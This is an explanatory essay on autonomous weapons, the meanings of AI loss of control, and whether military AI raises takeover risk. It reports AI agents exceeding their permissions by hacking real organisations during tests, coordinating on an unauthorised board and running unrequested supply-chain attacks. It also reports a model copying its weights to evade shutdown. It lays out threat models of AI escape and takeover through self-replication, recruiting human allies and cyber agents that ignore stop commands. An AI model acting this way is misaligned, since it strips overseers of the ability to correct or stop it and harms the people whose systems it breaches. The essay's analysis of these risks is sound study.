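# Autonomous weapons, loss of control over AI, and the cost of military restraint

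## What autonomous weapons are, and what losing control of AI means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to defend against missiles and aircraft. Newer ones carry AI software that lets them look for targets in many more kinds of places. Governments have argued for over ten years about whether these weapons need their own rules. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep working on the question for two more years, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

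Loss of control is a separate worry from autonomous weapons. It means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human society. The popular image of the killer robot combines the two worries, which causes a good deal of confusion.

People who argue about military AI tend to make three claims together. The first is that the main risk of losing control of AI comes from very capable general-purpose models (AI models usable for many tasks), whether or not anyone arms them, rather than from autonomous and AI-assisted weapons. The second is that restraint, a deliberate limit on developing, fielding or using a military AI capability, would leave the United States behind its rivals. The third is a judgment about public alarm over AI weapons, which some consider good and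 others bad.

The claims are made together because each seems to support the next. If humans are unlikely to lose control of AI through weapons, then limits on weapons give little protection against that danger. If the limits would also lose the United States its military position, they don't seem worthwhile, and alarm that pushes politicians towards them does harm. Someone who rejects the first claim can instead conclude that the limits are worth the military loss and that alarm is what persuades voters to accept it. But the claims depend on each other less than they seem to. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people while its operators remain in full control of it, so a person could accept the first claim and still want limits. All three claims came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude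 in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* takes that dispute as evidence that the public argument needs clearer terms.

### Who decides on the attack

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This definition depends on whether an operator must intervene after activation, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator" and the new one drops "human", but the new version defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller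 than it sounds.

Human control means a person's practical ability to understand, limit and stop a use of force. Militaries arrange it in roughly three ways.

When each attack needs approval, the machine may search for, recognise and track targets, but a person must agree before it strikes. This arrangement is called having a "human in the loop". The nearest Pentagon term is "semi-autonomous", which covers weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Some weapons are kept in this class by choice. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target.

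Under supervision with a veto, the machine attacks unless a person, described as "on the loop", stops it. The usual reason for this arrangement is speed. The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which too much arrives too fast for anyone to approve every shot. The rules did not let those weapons select people as targets. The US definition of autonomous weapons explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override.

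People call a weapon fully autonomous, or "out of the loop", when a person decides where and when to launch it but has no role after that. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, can detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters in this way.

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than any one of these arrangements. American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

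The labels also describe formal roles, which may involve little actual control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law, argues that supervisors who have seconds to react and are used to trusting the screen end up approving whatever the machine proposes. The group has a position to defend, but the mechanism is plausible. It applies to supervisors who must approve an action as well as those who can only veto one, so a person can be in the loop and still control very little.

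Much military AI leaves the decision to attack to a human. An AI-assisted weapon is a weapon or targeting process in which AI finds, ranks or tracks targets while a human decides whether to attack. Decision support is software that analyses information and recommends actions to commanders without carrying them out. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, began as software that picked out objects in drone footage faster than human analysts could, and people then decided what to do about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that American forces used Claude inside Maven in the Iran war of 2026. If those reports are right, a general-purpose model has already helped with targeting, which it can do without an autonomous weapon.

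### Autonomy is older than modern AI

An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and some military drones are not autonomous weapons. Under defined conditions, the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles can all attack without a person firing each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation says autonomy in weapons has existed for half a century.

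The software has changed. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out why the system fired after an accident. Machine-learning software gets its rules from training data and can fail without warning on scenes unlike that data. For example, a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston may do badly over Russia or Germany. This makes some mistakes more likely and harder to trace, but it does not by itself make a weapon more likely to oppose its operators. A vision program that mistakes a bus for a tank has no goal that it would resist correction to protect.

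It is hard to tell from public sources how widely fully autonomous weapons are used. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets when jamming has cut its radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software kept the drones on course after they lost signal. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those drones chose their own targets.

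Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces do not currently have authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it knows of no report that they do. The Pentagon has not said so directly, but it is clearly moving toward autonomous warfare. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is still a proposal with a target date of October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

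### Three things people call loss of control

"Loss of control" is an even looser term than "autonomous weapon". A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss-of-control events, called it "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that in the defence sector it can also refer to an enemy taking over a nuclear or autonomous weapon, to stolen information, or to a mishap in air combat.

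For the argument about weapons, three senses matter: malfunction, lost recall and resistance to correction.

In a malfunction, a fault makes the system do something nobody intended, and the fault may lie outside the machine. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, failures in human-machine interaction, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes. Safety engineers use the broadest version of this sense of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that counts control as lost whenever a system leaves set safety limits, even if every component worked as designed. By that standard, people often lose control of machines and usually regain it by switching something off.

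Lost recall is different because the system may be working perfectly while its operators cannot reach it. Militaries often accept this knowingly, since one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons is that they can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that jamming also leaves nobody able to call off a mistaken attack. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but the gunner fixes its aim before firing. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, and so is more likely to want to stop it after launch.

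Most AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that a capable system resists correction. It defeats attempts to stop or change it, for instance by hiding what it does, disabling a monitor or copying itself elsewhere. The usual explanation starts with misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. Staying in operation, gathering resources and avoiding interference help with almost any such aim, so a system that plans well enough may do these things even if nobody designed it to seek survival or power. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, single out this case because it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable. They also note that misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since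 good enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system.

The evidence for this last sense is thinner than for the other two. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't imply a low probability. Most of the findings came from artificial test settings, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but too weak to let a system escape control. It was published before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

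Definitions also differ in how severe a loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues cover this range with three categories. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example.

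### Four cases

Misuse is different from loss of control because the weapon does what its commander wants, and the commander is at fault.

If an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, that is a malfunction in the broad sense, which includes cases where the crew was confused. The crew did not want the result, so half of the definition of loss of control applies. The other half normally does not, because the crew can order the battery to cease fire, and on the scale of Stix and colleagues the event is probably a deviation. The case is harder to classify if the battery fires several missiles before anyone can react, because the crew could not stop it for those few seconds and none of the definitions gives a minimum duration.

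If a regime orders drones to kill protesters and they do, the regime has misused the drones but still controls them. The more reliably the drones obey, the worse it is for the protesters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that one group can have control of a situation while another has lost it. On this account, the protesters have lost control almost completely, although no machine has gained any. That is a fair description of what happens to the victims, but it applies the same term to obedient and disobedient weapons, which need very different remedies. Defining loss of control as loss by the operators keeps the two cases separate.

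A swarm of drones that keeps attacking after its operators send a recall signal is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because the category depends on the cause. If the enemy has jammed the link, it is lost recall. If a bug makes the drones discard a valid signal, it is a malfunction. If the planning software learned in training that recalled drones score no hits, and now treats the signal as an obstacle, it would be a crude form of resistance to correction. All three would look the same to someone watching the drones. The harm is limited in each case because drones run out of fuel and explosives, and designers can lower that limit. The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft not to pick new targets after losing contact.

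The last case is a general-purpose system that evades shutdown, which meets both halves of the definition without involving a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes at least one laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. How serious a real case would be depends on whether people could regain control with great difficulty or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on this distinction. This case can also overlap with misuse. If a saboteur instructed the system to evade shutdown, the saboteur still controls it for the time being, even though its developer has lost control.

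### Where the definitions run out

Some weapons are hard to classify because the definitions mix what a machine can do with what its users let it do. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called this full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Classification is also difficult when a human chooses a group of targets rather than each one. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts them one by one across the area, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets, and so whether the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

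The American directive does not apply to autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace, according to a summary of its scope by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. A military cyber agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state with little or no human direction, is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the directive. Yet it may be the military system most like the general-purpose system that evades shutdown, because it would be designed to break into computers and hide there.

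With decision support, people can lose control without any system resisting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer oversee it in a meaningful way. A headquarters that accepts every AI recommendation might fit this description, even though each officer could reject one at any time. It would also be hard to say when control was lost.

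The choice of definition also partly settles the first claim before anyone looks at evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only general-purpose systems, so a drone swarm running narrow targeting software could never be an instance of loss of control, however many people it killed after its operators tried to call it back. Under the safety engineers' definition, every friendly-fire accident with an automated battery counts as loss of control. People who disagree about whether weapons are the main route to losing control may therefore agree about every fact. The claim is only worth testing if it concerns resistance to correction and the severe outcomes people fear from it, and if it leaves open whether weapons could help bring those outcomes about.

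## Whether losing control of AI depends on weapons

The argument that weapons are not the main route to losing control of AI has four premises, and the fourth is supposed to follow from the first three.

1. Loss of control comes from what a system can do and what it aims at, together with the failure of attempts to correct it. It does not come from the system's being armed.
2. A capable enough system could get the means of doing harm for itself, through computer networks, money and people.
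3. Today's autonomous weapons do one narrow job, and they depend on people for fuel, ammunition and maintenance.
4. So removing autonomous weapons would leave most of the risk in place.

"Loss of control" here means that an AI system resists correction. The term does not cover malfunctions or jammed radio links, because these happen often to armed machines and counting them would make the first premise false.

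### An argument that leaves weapons out

The reasoning behind the first premise predates the current dispute over military AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended it in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). Neither book lists the argument's premises, so *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) reconstructs the argument from these and other works.

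In their version, people could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence and may be unable to control it. We can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, so the uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values. Pursuing sub-goals that serve almost any aim, such as gathering resources, would then bring it into conflict with people, a step known as the instrumental convergence thesis. It follows that people could build AI that threatens humanity's existence.

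None of these steps involves a weapon, and neither do most of Bostrom's and Russell's examples. In one of Russell's, which Vold and Harris quote, someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst that works but also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates.

The conclusion is only that such a system is possible. Vold and Harris call the risk very improbable, and think it depends on assumptions about what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how much of the physical world it could change. The argument doesn't include the comparison with other routes needed to show that this is the *main* route to losing control.

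Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much stronger claim. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The reason, according to MIRI's *The Problem*, is that a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles to finish long and complicated tasks, and people who want to switch it off or change its goal are obstacles. The statement compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent.

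MIRI adds that the result would be the same whether a company or a military built the system, in a democracy or a dictatorship. If so, a defence ministry would do little to reduce the danger by disarming its AI. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. That number is an opinion, and few people hold it so confidently. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has given estimates of 10% over 20 years and of more than 50%, and the statement quotes both.

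The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that also campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes the same point for a general audience in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It calls the fear of robots a misconception and holds that a misaligned superhuman system "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Its example of a machine with a goal is a heat-seeking missile, which is a good test of the first premise because it is armed and will pursue its target. But a missile can't work out that its operators might want to stop it, or act to prevent them, so people don't worry about missiles taking over.

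### Two imagined worlds

The first premise is easier to judge if we separate the two things that killer-robot stories combine.

A company could lose control of an AI system even if every government had given up autonomous weapons and inspectors had confirmed it. Suppose the system is better than any person at research, hacking and persuasion, and training has left it with an aim its developers did not intend. It predicts that they would change the aim if they knew, so it conceals the aim and copies itself to computers the company doesn't know about. When the company tries to shut it down, the copies keep running. The company has then fully lost control, even though nobody has died yet.

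In a world with a hundred million armed drones and no general AI, a faulty update could make every drone in the air attack whatever moves. The death toll could be appalling, but people would be back in control after some hours or days. Each drone that strikes destroys itself, and the others run out of power. Their software can only recognise people and vehicles, steer and detonate, so they can't order new batteries, lie to an engineer or persuade a factory manager to make more drones.

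So a system can escape control without weapons, and an armed machine can cause a catastrophe without escaping control for long. This is enough to support the first premise. The thought experiment doesn't establish much more, because its first world assumes a superhuman system that can evade shutdown, and whether anyone could build one is in dispute. It also doesn't cover a world with both the system and the drones, which may be where we are heading.

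The Future of Life Institute gives a reason to doubt that the second world is so safe from loss of control. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous weapons as one of the two most likely ways for AI to become dangerous. The institute expects designers to make these weapons very hard to turn off, because enemies will try to disable them, and says "humans could plausibly lose control" of the situation even with narrow AI. This seems right about wars, since two armies of drones might keep fighting after both governments wanted to stop. That would be lost recall on an enormous scale, but the drones would not be protecting aims of their own. The fighting would end when the drones or supplies ran out, while a system that can plan and acquire resources has no such end point. The institute also says that the danger grows as the weapons become more intelligent, and at that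 point the second world starts to turn into the first.

Hinton described a scenario in which killer drones with neural networks somehow learn to operate independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. Vold and Harris consider how this could happen. If someone has hacked the drones, a malicious person is using them. If the drones have malfunctioned, the harm may be severe, but any technology can malfunction. If the malfunction sets off rapid self-improvement and the drones end up with goals hostile to people, the scenario becomes the original argument about superhuman AI, which doesn't depend on the AI being armed. Vold and Harris conclude that autonomous weapons pose at most an indirect threat to humanity's existence, for example by making wars more likely.

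### AI agents that reached other people's computers

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence that AI systems would act against their operators' wishes came from artificial tests. Several incidents that year involved real computers and victims.

The largest incident began in a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a separate investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000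 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

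On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported related behaviour in simulations that reached no real system. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets lay outside the assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so the figures don't estimate how often the public version would do this.

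None of these cases involved a weapon in the ordinary sense. Hacking skill counts as one only if the word covers any ability that can hurt someone, and then every capable system is armed and the question about weapons has no content. The incidents fit the first premise well, because general-purpose models had enough ability to get into other people's computers and pursued something their operators had not asked for. In the Hugging Face case, the operators also took a week to notice. The agents apparently broke into a company to find out how a test was scored, and that mundane aim is closer to what Bostrom and Russell had in mind than malice would be.

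These incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI takeover is feasible. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, which it could not have done if it had lost control of its models altogether. The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were tests of hacking, so the models were already trying to break into systems, and the description of Anthropic's evaluations as "misconfigured" suggests that whoever set them up was partly to blame. Breaking into a server is also much easier than keeping control of it against people who know about the intrusion, and gaining lasting power over a society is harder still. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incidents look like deviations, the mildest category.

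The agents in these incidents had no access to weapons, so we can't learn from them whether armed agents would have been harder to stop.

### Money, computers and people

The second premise is that a capable enough system would not need anyone to arm it. The most detailed case for this that does not assume superhuman intelligence is Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky assumes systems that can do roughly what a person can do remotely from a computer, and argues that their power would come from their numbers.

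Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run some 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included. The inputs are rough guesses from an older forecasting report, and the result could be off by a factor of ten or more, but even a tenth as many copies would far outnumber those forces.

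If such a population of AIs set out to take power, it would first have to keep people from switching off its servers. Cold Takes suggests that the AIs might use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and computers so that people owned or leased everything on paper. Or the AIs might pretend to work for a company while using its machines for something else. Once they had a safe base, they could earn more money, buy more computers and develop weapons. Karnofsky expects that by then people would have put AI in charge of many drones and aircraft anyway. He thinks this would make it "pretty straightforward" for the AIs to defend some territory, but he doesn't consider it strictly necessary.

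Other versions rely on greater intelligence. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, or about two centuries of thought each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but argues that fast thinkers find ways to need fewer experiments. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as summarised by The Spectator, an escaped system called Sable gathers human followers and funds organised crime. It also manipulates a man through gambling wins and uses his money to have a laboratory built in a remote barn.

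In these stories, Karnofsky's AIs make military equipment, and Sable's barn produces biological agents. The second premise therefore means that a system could acquire the force for a takeover on its own, not that it could do without force. A treaty that stopped armies from fielding autonomous weapons would remove one source of that force among several.

It is much less clear whether any of this would work. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists among the open questions whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. One reason for doubt is that computers need people to keep them running. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defines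 "self-sufficient AI" as systems that run their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots and could carry on if all humans died. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity.

That is a good argument against early extinction but a weaker one against takeover. A system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, and it might do so by paying electricians or threatening them. Many human rulers have stayed in charge for decades without knowing how to repair a power line. The dependence gives people leverage because electricians can refuse to work, but to use it they have to know whom they are working for, and most of them don't in Karnofsky's scenario.

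### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the military, has made the most systematic attempt to test the second premise. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It starts from the view that extinction is very hard to bring about, because people are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt.

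They found no scenario in which AI would clearly be able to kill everyone, but they could not rule one out. They thought a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A disease would need to be almost totally lethal and to reach isolated communities. A plague that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. It seemed possible in principle to make the planet too hot to live on with very potent greenhouse gases, but somebody would have to manufacture them on an industrial scale without being stopped.

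RAND also listed what an AI would need in any of these cases. It would have to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, win human help while hiding what it was doing, and survive without people to maintain it. Meeting all four requirements would be difficult. But the second is relevant to weapons, because the physical systems RAND had in mind include launch systems for nuclear missiles. An AI with authority over them would already have met that requirement.

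The usual reply is that RAND tested the wrong outcome. A takeover requires lasting power over people, and extinction is only one possible result. A system that already ruled could take its time, setting one part of the population against another, as human regimes have done with quite simple technology, or waiting until robots could do the maintenance. On this view, causing extinction quickly and against resistance is hard, but it becomes much easier once an AI has taken control. MIRI's discussion of motives also challenges the first item in RAND's list, because MIRI expects a system to kill people as a side effect of using up land, energy and materials, without wishing to kill anyone.

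Another reply is that researchers can't expect to foresee what a much more intelligent opponent would do, any more than a weak chess player can predict the moves that will beat him. This has some merit, since RAND's three researchers could have missed a workable plan. But no number of failed searches could refute this argument, so critics can fairly ask for at least one strategy that holds up under detailed examination. Even a very intelligent system has limited tools and must obey physics. MIRI considers the specifics impossible to predict and argues instead that many different paths end in catastrophe. That may be true, but proponents of this claim have not shown it for any one path from beginning to end.

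Causing human extinction is therefore harder than popular accounts suggest, and RAND's result should lower estimates of the probability of a quick extinction. It should have much less effect on estimates of the probability of a takeover that leaves people alive. The second premise remains plausible for systems much more capable than those of 2026, but it is unproven for any system.

### Fuel, ammunition and repairs

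The third premise is about the weapons themselves. An attack drone flies until its battery or fuel runs out, and many types destroy themselves when they hit something, so a swarm of them shrinks with each successful strike. Guns and missile launchers need reloading. Each weapon depends on depots, trucks, mechanics and factories, and people can cut off the supply at any stage. If an army's drones attacked it, the army could bomb their depot or wait until they ran out of power.

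Limits on fuel and ammunition are a good reason to think that a rebellion of today's drones would be short, but it could still do harm. A landmine, about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be, needs no fuel and can kill for decades after a war. A single nuclear weapon can do enormous damage without resupply. The limits restrict how long armed machines could hold out against people, which a takeover would require, but we can infer little from them about how many people would die in the meantime.

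Supporters of the argument tend to overlook that data centres also depend on people, who supply their electricity, cooling and spare parts. If dependence on supplies makes armed drones unthreatening, it should make the superhuman system unthreatening too, which would undermine the second premise. The two cases differ because a general-purpose system, unlike a targeting program, might persuade, pay or deceive the people it depends on, and could move its copies elsewhere if one site lost power. The narrow abilities of today's weapons, much more than their need for fuel, therefore keep them from being a route to takeover.

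Current weapon designs are narrow, but that may change. Press reports about Claude and Project Maven suggest that general-purpose models are already entering military systems. A model that helps choose targets can also do many other things. Supply is changing too. If software scheduled deliveries, ran factories and directed repair robots, fewer people would be in a position to cut off an army's supplies. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency describes the extreme of this process, which no army is close to reaching.

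### Why "not the main route" does not mean "irrelevant"

There is a neat argument that the fourth premise follows from the first three. Suppose an armed AI system does something its operators don't want, and they try to stop it. If they succeed, however long it takes and however many people die, it was not the kind of system that takes over. If they can never stop it, it was capable enough to have acquired weapons anyway. In both cases, giving it weapons did not decide whether humanity kept control.

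The second half of this argument overlooks systems that might be able to hold out against their operators for a while, but only with weapons they could not have obtained by themselves. Karnofsky's account allows for such systems. His AIs need a base where nobody can switch them off, and he suggests that people might hesitate to attack a base that had enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. An AI that had to build or buy that power would be exposed for months or years, and the authorities might catch it. An AI already running part of an air force could skip that period. Weapons could therefore be decisive for these systems, which may well arrive before ones that can get everything for themselves.

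An AI system that fired missiles early would reveal itself, and even governments that rarely agree would probably start switching off data centres. A system able to plan would therefore have good reason not to use the weapons until it was sure of winning. This makes an early armed revolt by a capable AI less likely, but it is little reassurance about weapons that such a system controls and has not yet used.

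Autonomous weapons could account for a small share of the risk of an AI takeover and still matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 10% and that it would be 9% in a world without autonomous weapons. Weapons would not be the main route to a takeover, since nine-tenths of the risk would remain without them. Yet removing them would cut the chance of a disaster for everyone alive by one percentage point. Nobody knows the real numbers. MIRI's estimate of the total risk is far higher than 10% and Vold and Harris's is far lower, and neither gives a figure for the part that weapons contribute.

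The argument therefore supports a modest version of its conclusion. Banning autonomous weapons would not solve the problem of controlling very capable AI, and someone concerned only about takeover should start with the general-purpose systems. But the risk of takeover depends on which systems control which weapons. A ban on drones that can only recognise tanks would barely change that risk, while a rule that kept general-purpose systems away from the controls of an air force might change it noticeably.

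## How military AI could add to the risk of losing control

More capable military AI could increase the risk of an AI takeover in at least three ways. A state might build software that breaks into networks and survives there, and then be unable to remove it. Automated forces might let an AI system, or a few people directing one, take power without winning over any soldiers. War might push governments to use AI systems and give them more authority before anyone knows whether people can correct them. There is more evidence about the software than about automated forces or the effects of war.

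### Weapons made of software

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that AI safety researchers and specialists in military ethics have paid too little attention to military cyber agents. AI safety researchers mostly worry about superintelligence and seldom explain how it would do its damage. Specialists in military ethics concentrate on physical weapons, but a rogue drone, unlike a cyber agent, needs fuel and ammunition and soon runs out, so losing control of a drone is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar think governments will almost certainly have to deal with military cyber agents long before superintelligence.

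Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want cyber agents as soon as possible, even if nobody has fully tested them, and to aim them at the services that modern life depends on. They note that many states already use cyber weapons to attack or threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because disruption and the prospect of civilian deaths put pressure on the targeted government. A state could also use a cyber agent as a "dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect this to appeal particularly to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons.

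These motives are plausible, but Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. States also have a reason to hesitate, because enemy states often use the same commercial software. An agent that spread further than planned could also shut down power stations in the country that deployed it.

A cyber agent is harder to stop once it has copied itself. Defenders can shoot down a drone, or unplug the server if an agent runs on only one. But if the agent has put copies of itself on computers in many countries, they have to find every copy, because any they miss can start spreading again. Parts of a model can also run on different machines, with duplicates, so that the model keeps working when some machines go offline. Dubber and Lazar call this ability to replicate the decisive difference from a physical weapon. They think removing such an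 agent completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The agent might copy itself because its designers built it to, or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its task. The reason may not matter much in practice, because an AI system would also escape its developer by breaking into computers and hiding there. The weapon and the runaway system could therefore be the same program, and control would depend on that program treating its owner differently from everyone else.

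That could be hard to guarantee in a war. A command to stop is the message an enemy would most like to forge, so the designers would have to make the agent suspicious of such commands. Copies on disconnected networks would not receive a genuine one anyway. Both failures would normally be lost recall. But if training had rewarded the agent for surviving, it might ignore even a genuine command, which would be resistance to correction. Dubber and Lazar's argument holds in either case, since it relies on how software spreads and does not require the agent to have hidden aims.

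### What has changed since 2025

Dubber and Lazar's case was weakest, when they wrote, on whether an AI system could run a whole operation. They used a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, and found that specialised AI tools could already do six of them with little or no help. The exception was the last stage, in which an attacker inside a network decides what to do there. AI programs had been solving problems in hacking competitions since 2016, but Dubber and Lazar accepted that real networks are much messier. They thought an AI system that could plan this stage reliably was possible, but didn't claim that one existed.

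Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that some malware already copies itself and takes over other computers' processing power, but people still write the new versions. The Conficker worm went through many variants while a task force fought it, and humans designed each one. Scharre thinks malware that could assess a network and adapt to it would be much more dangerous.

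Evidence from 2026 makes this gap look smaller, and it is no longer a strong objection that AI systems can't put the stages of a cyberattack together. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks far more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service brief, updated in July 2026, for the claim that agents can find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and carry out intrusions with minimal human intervention.

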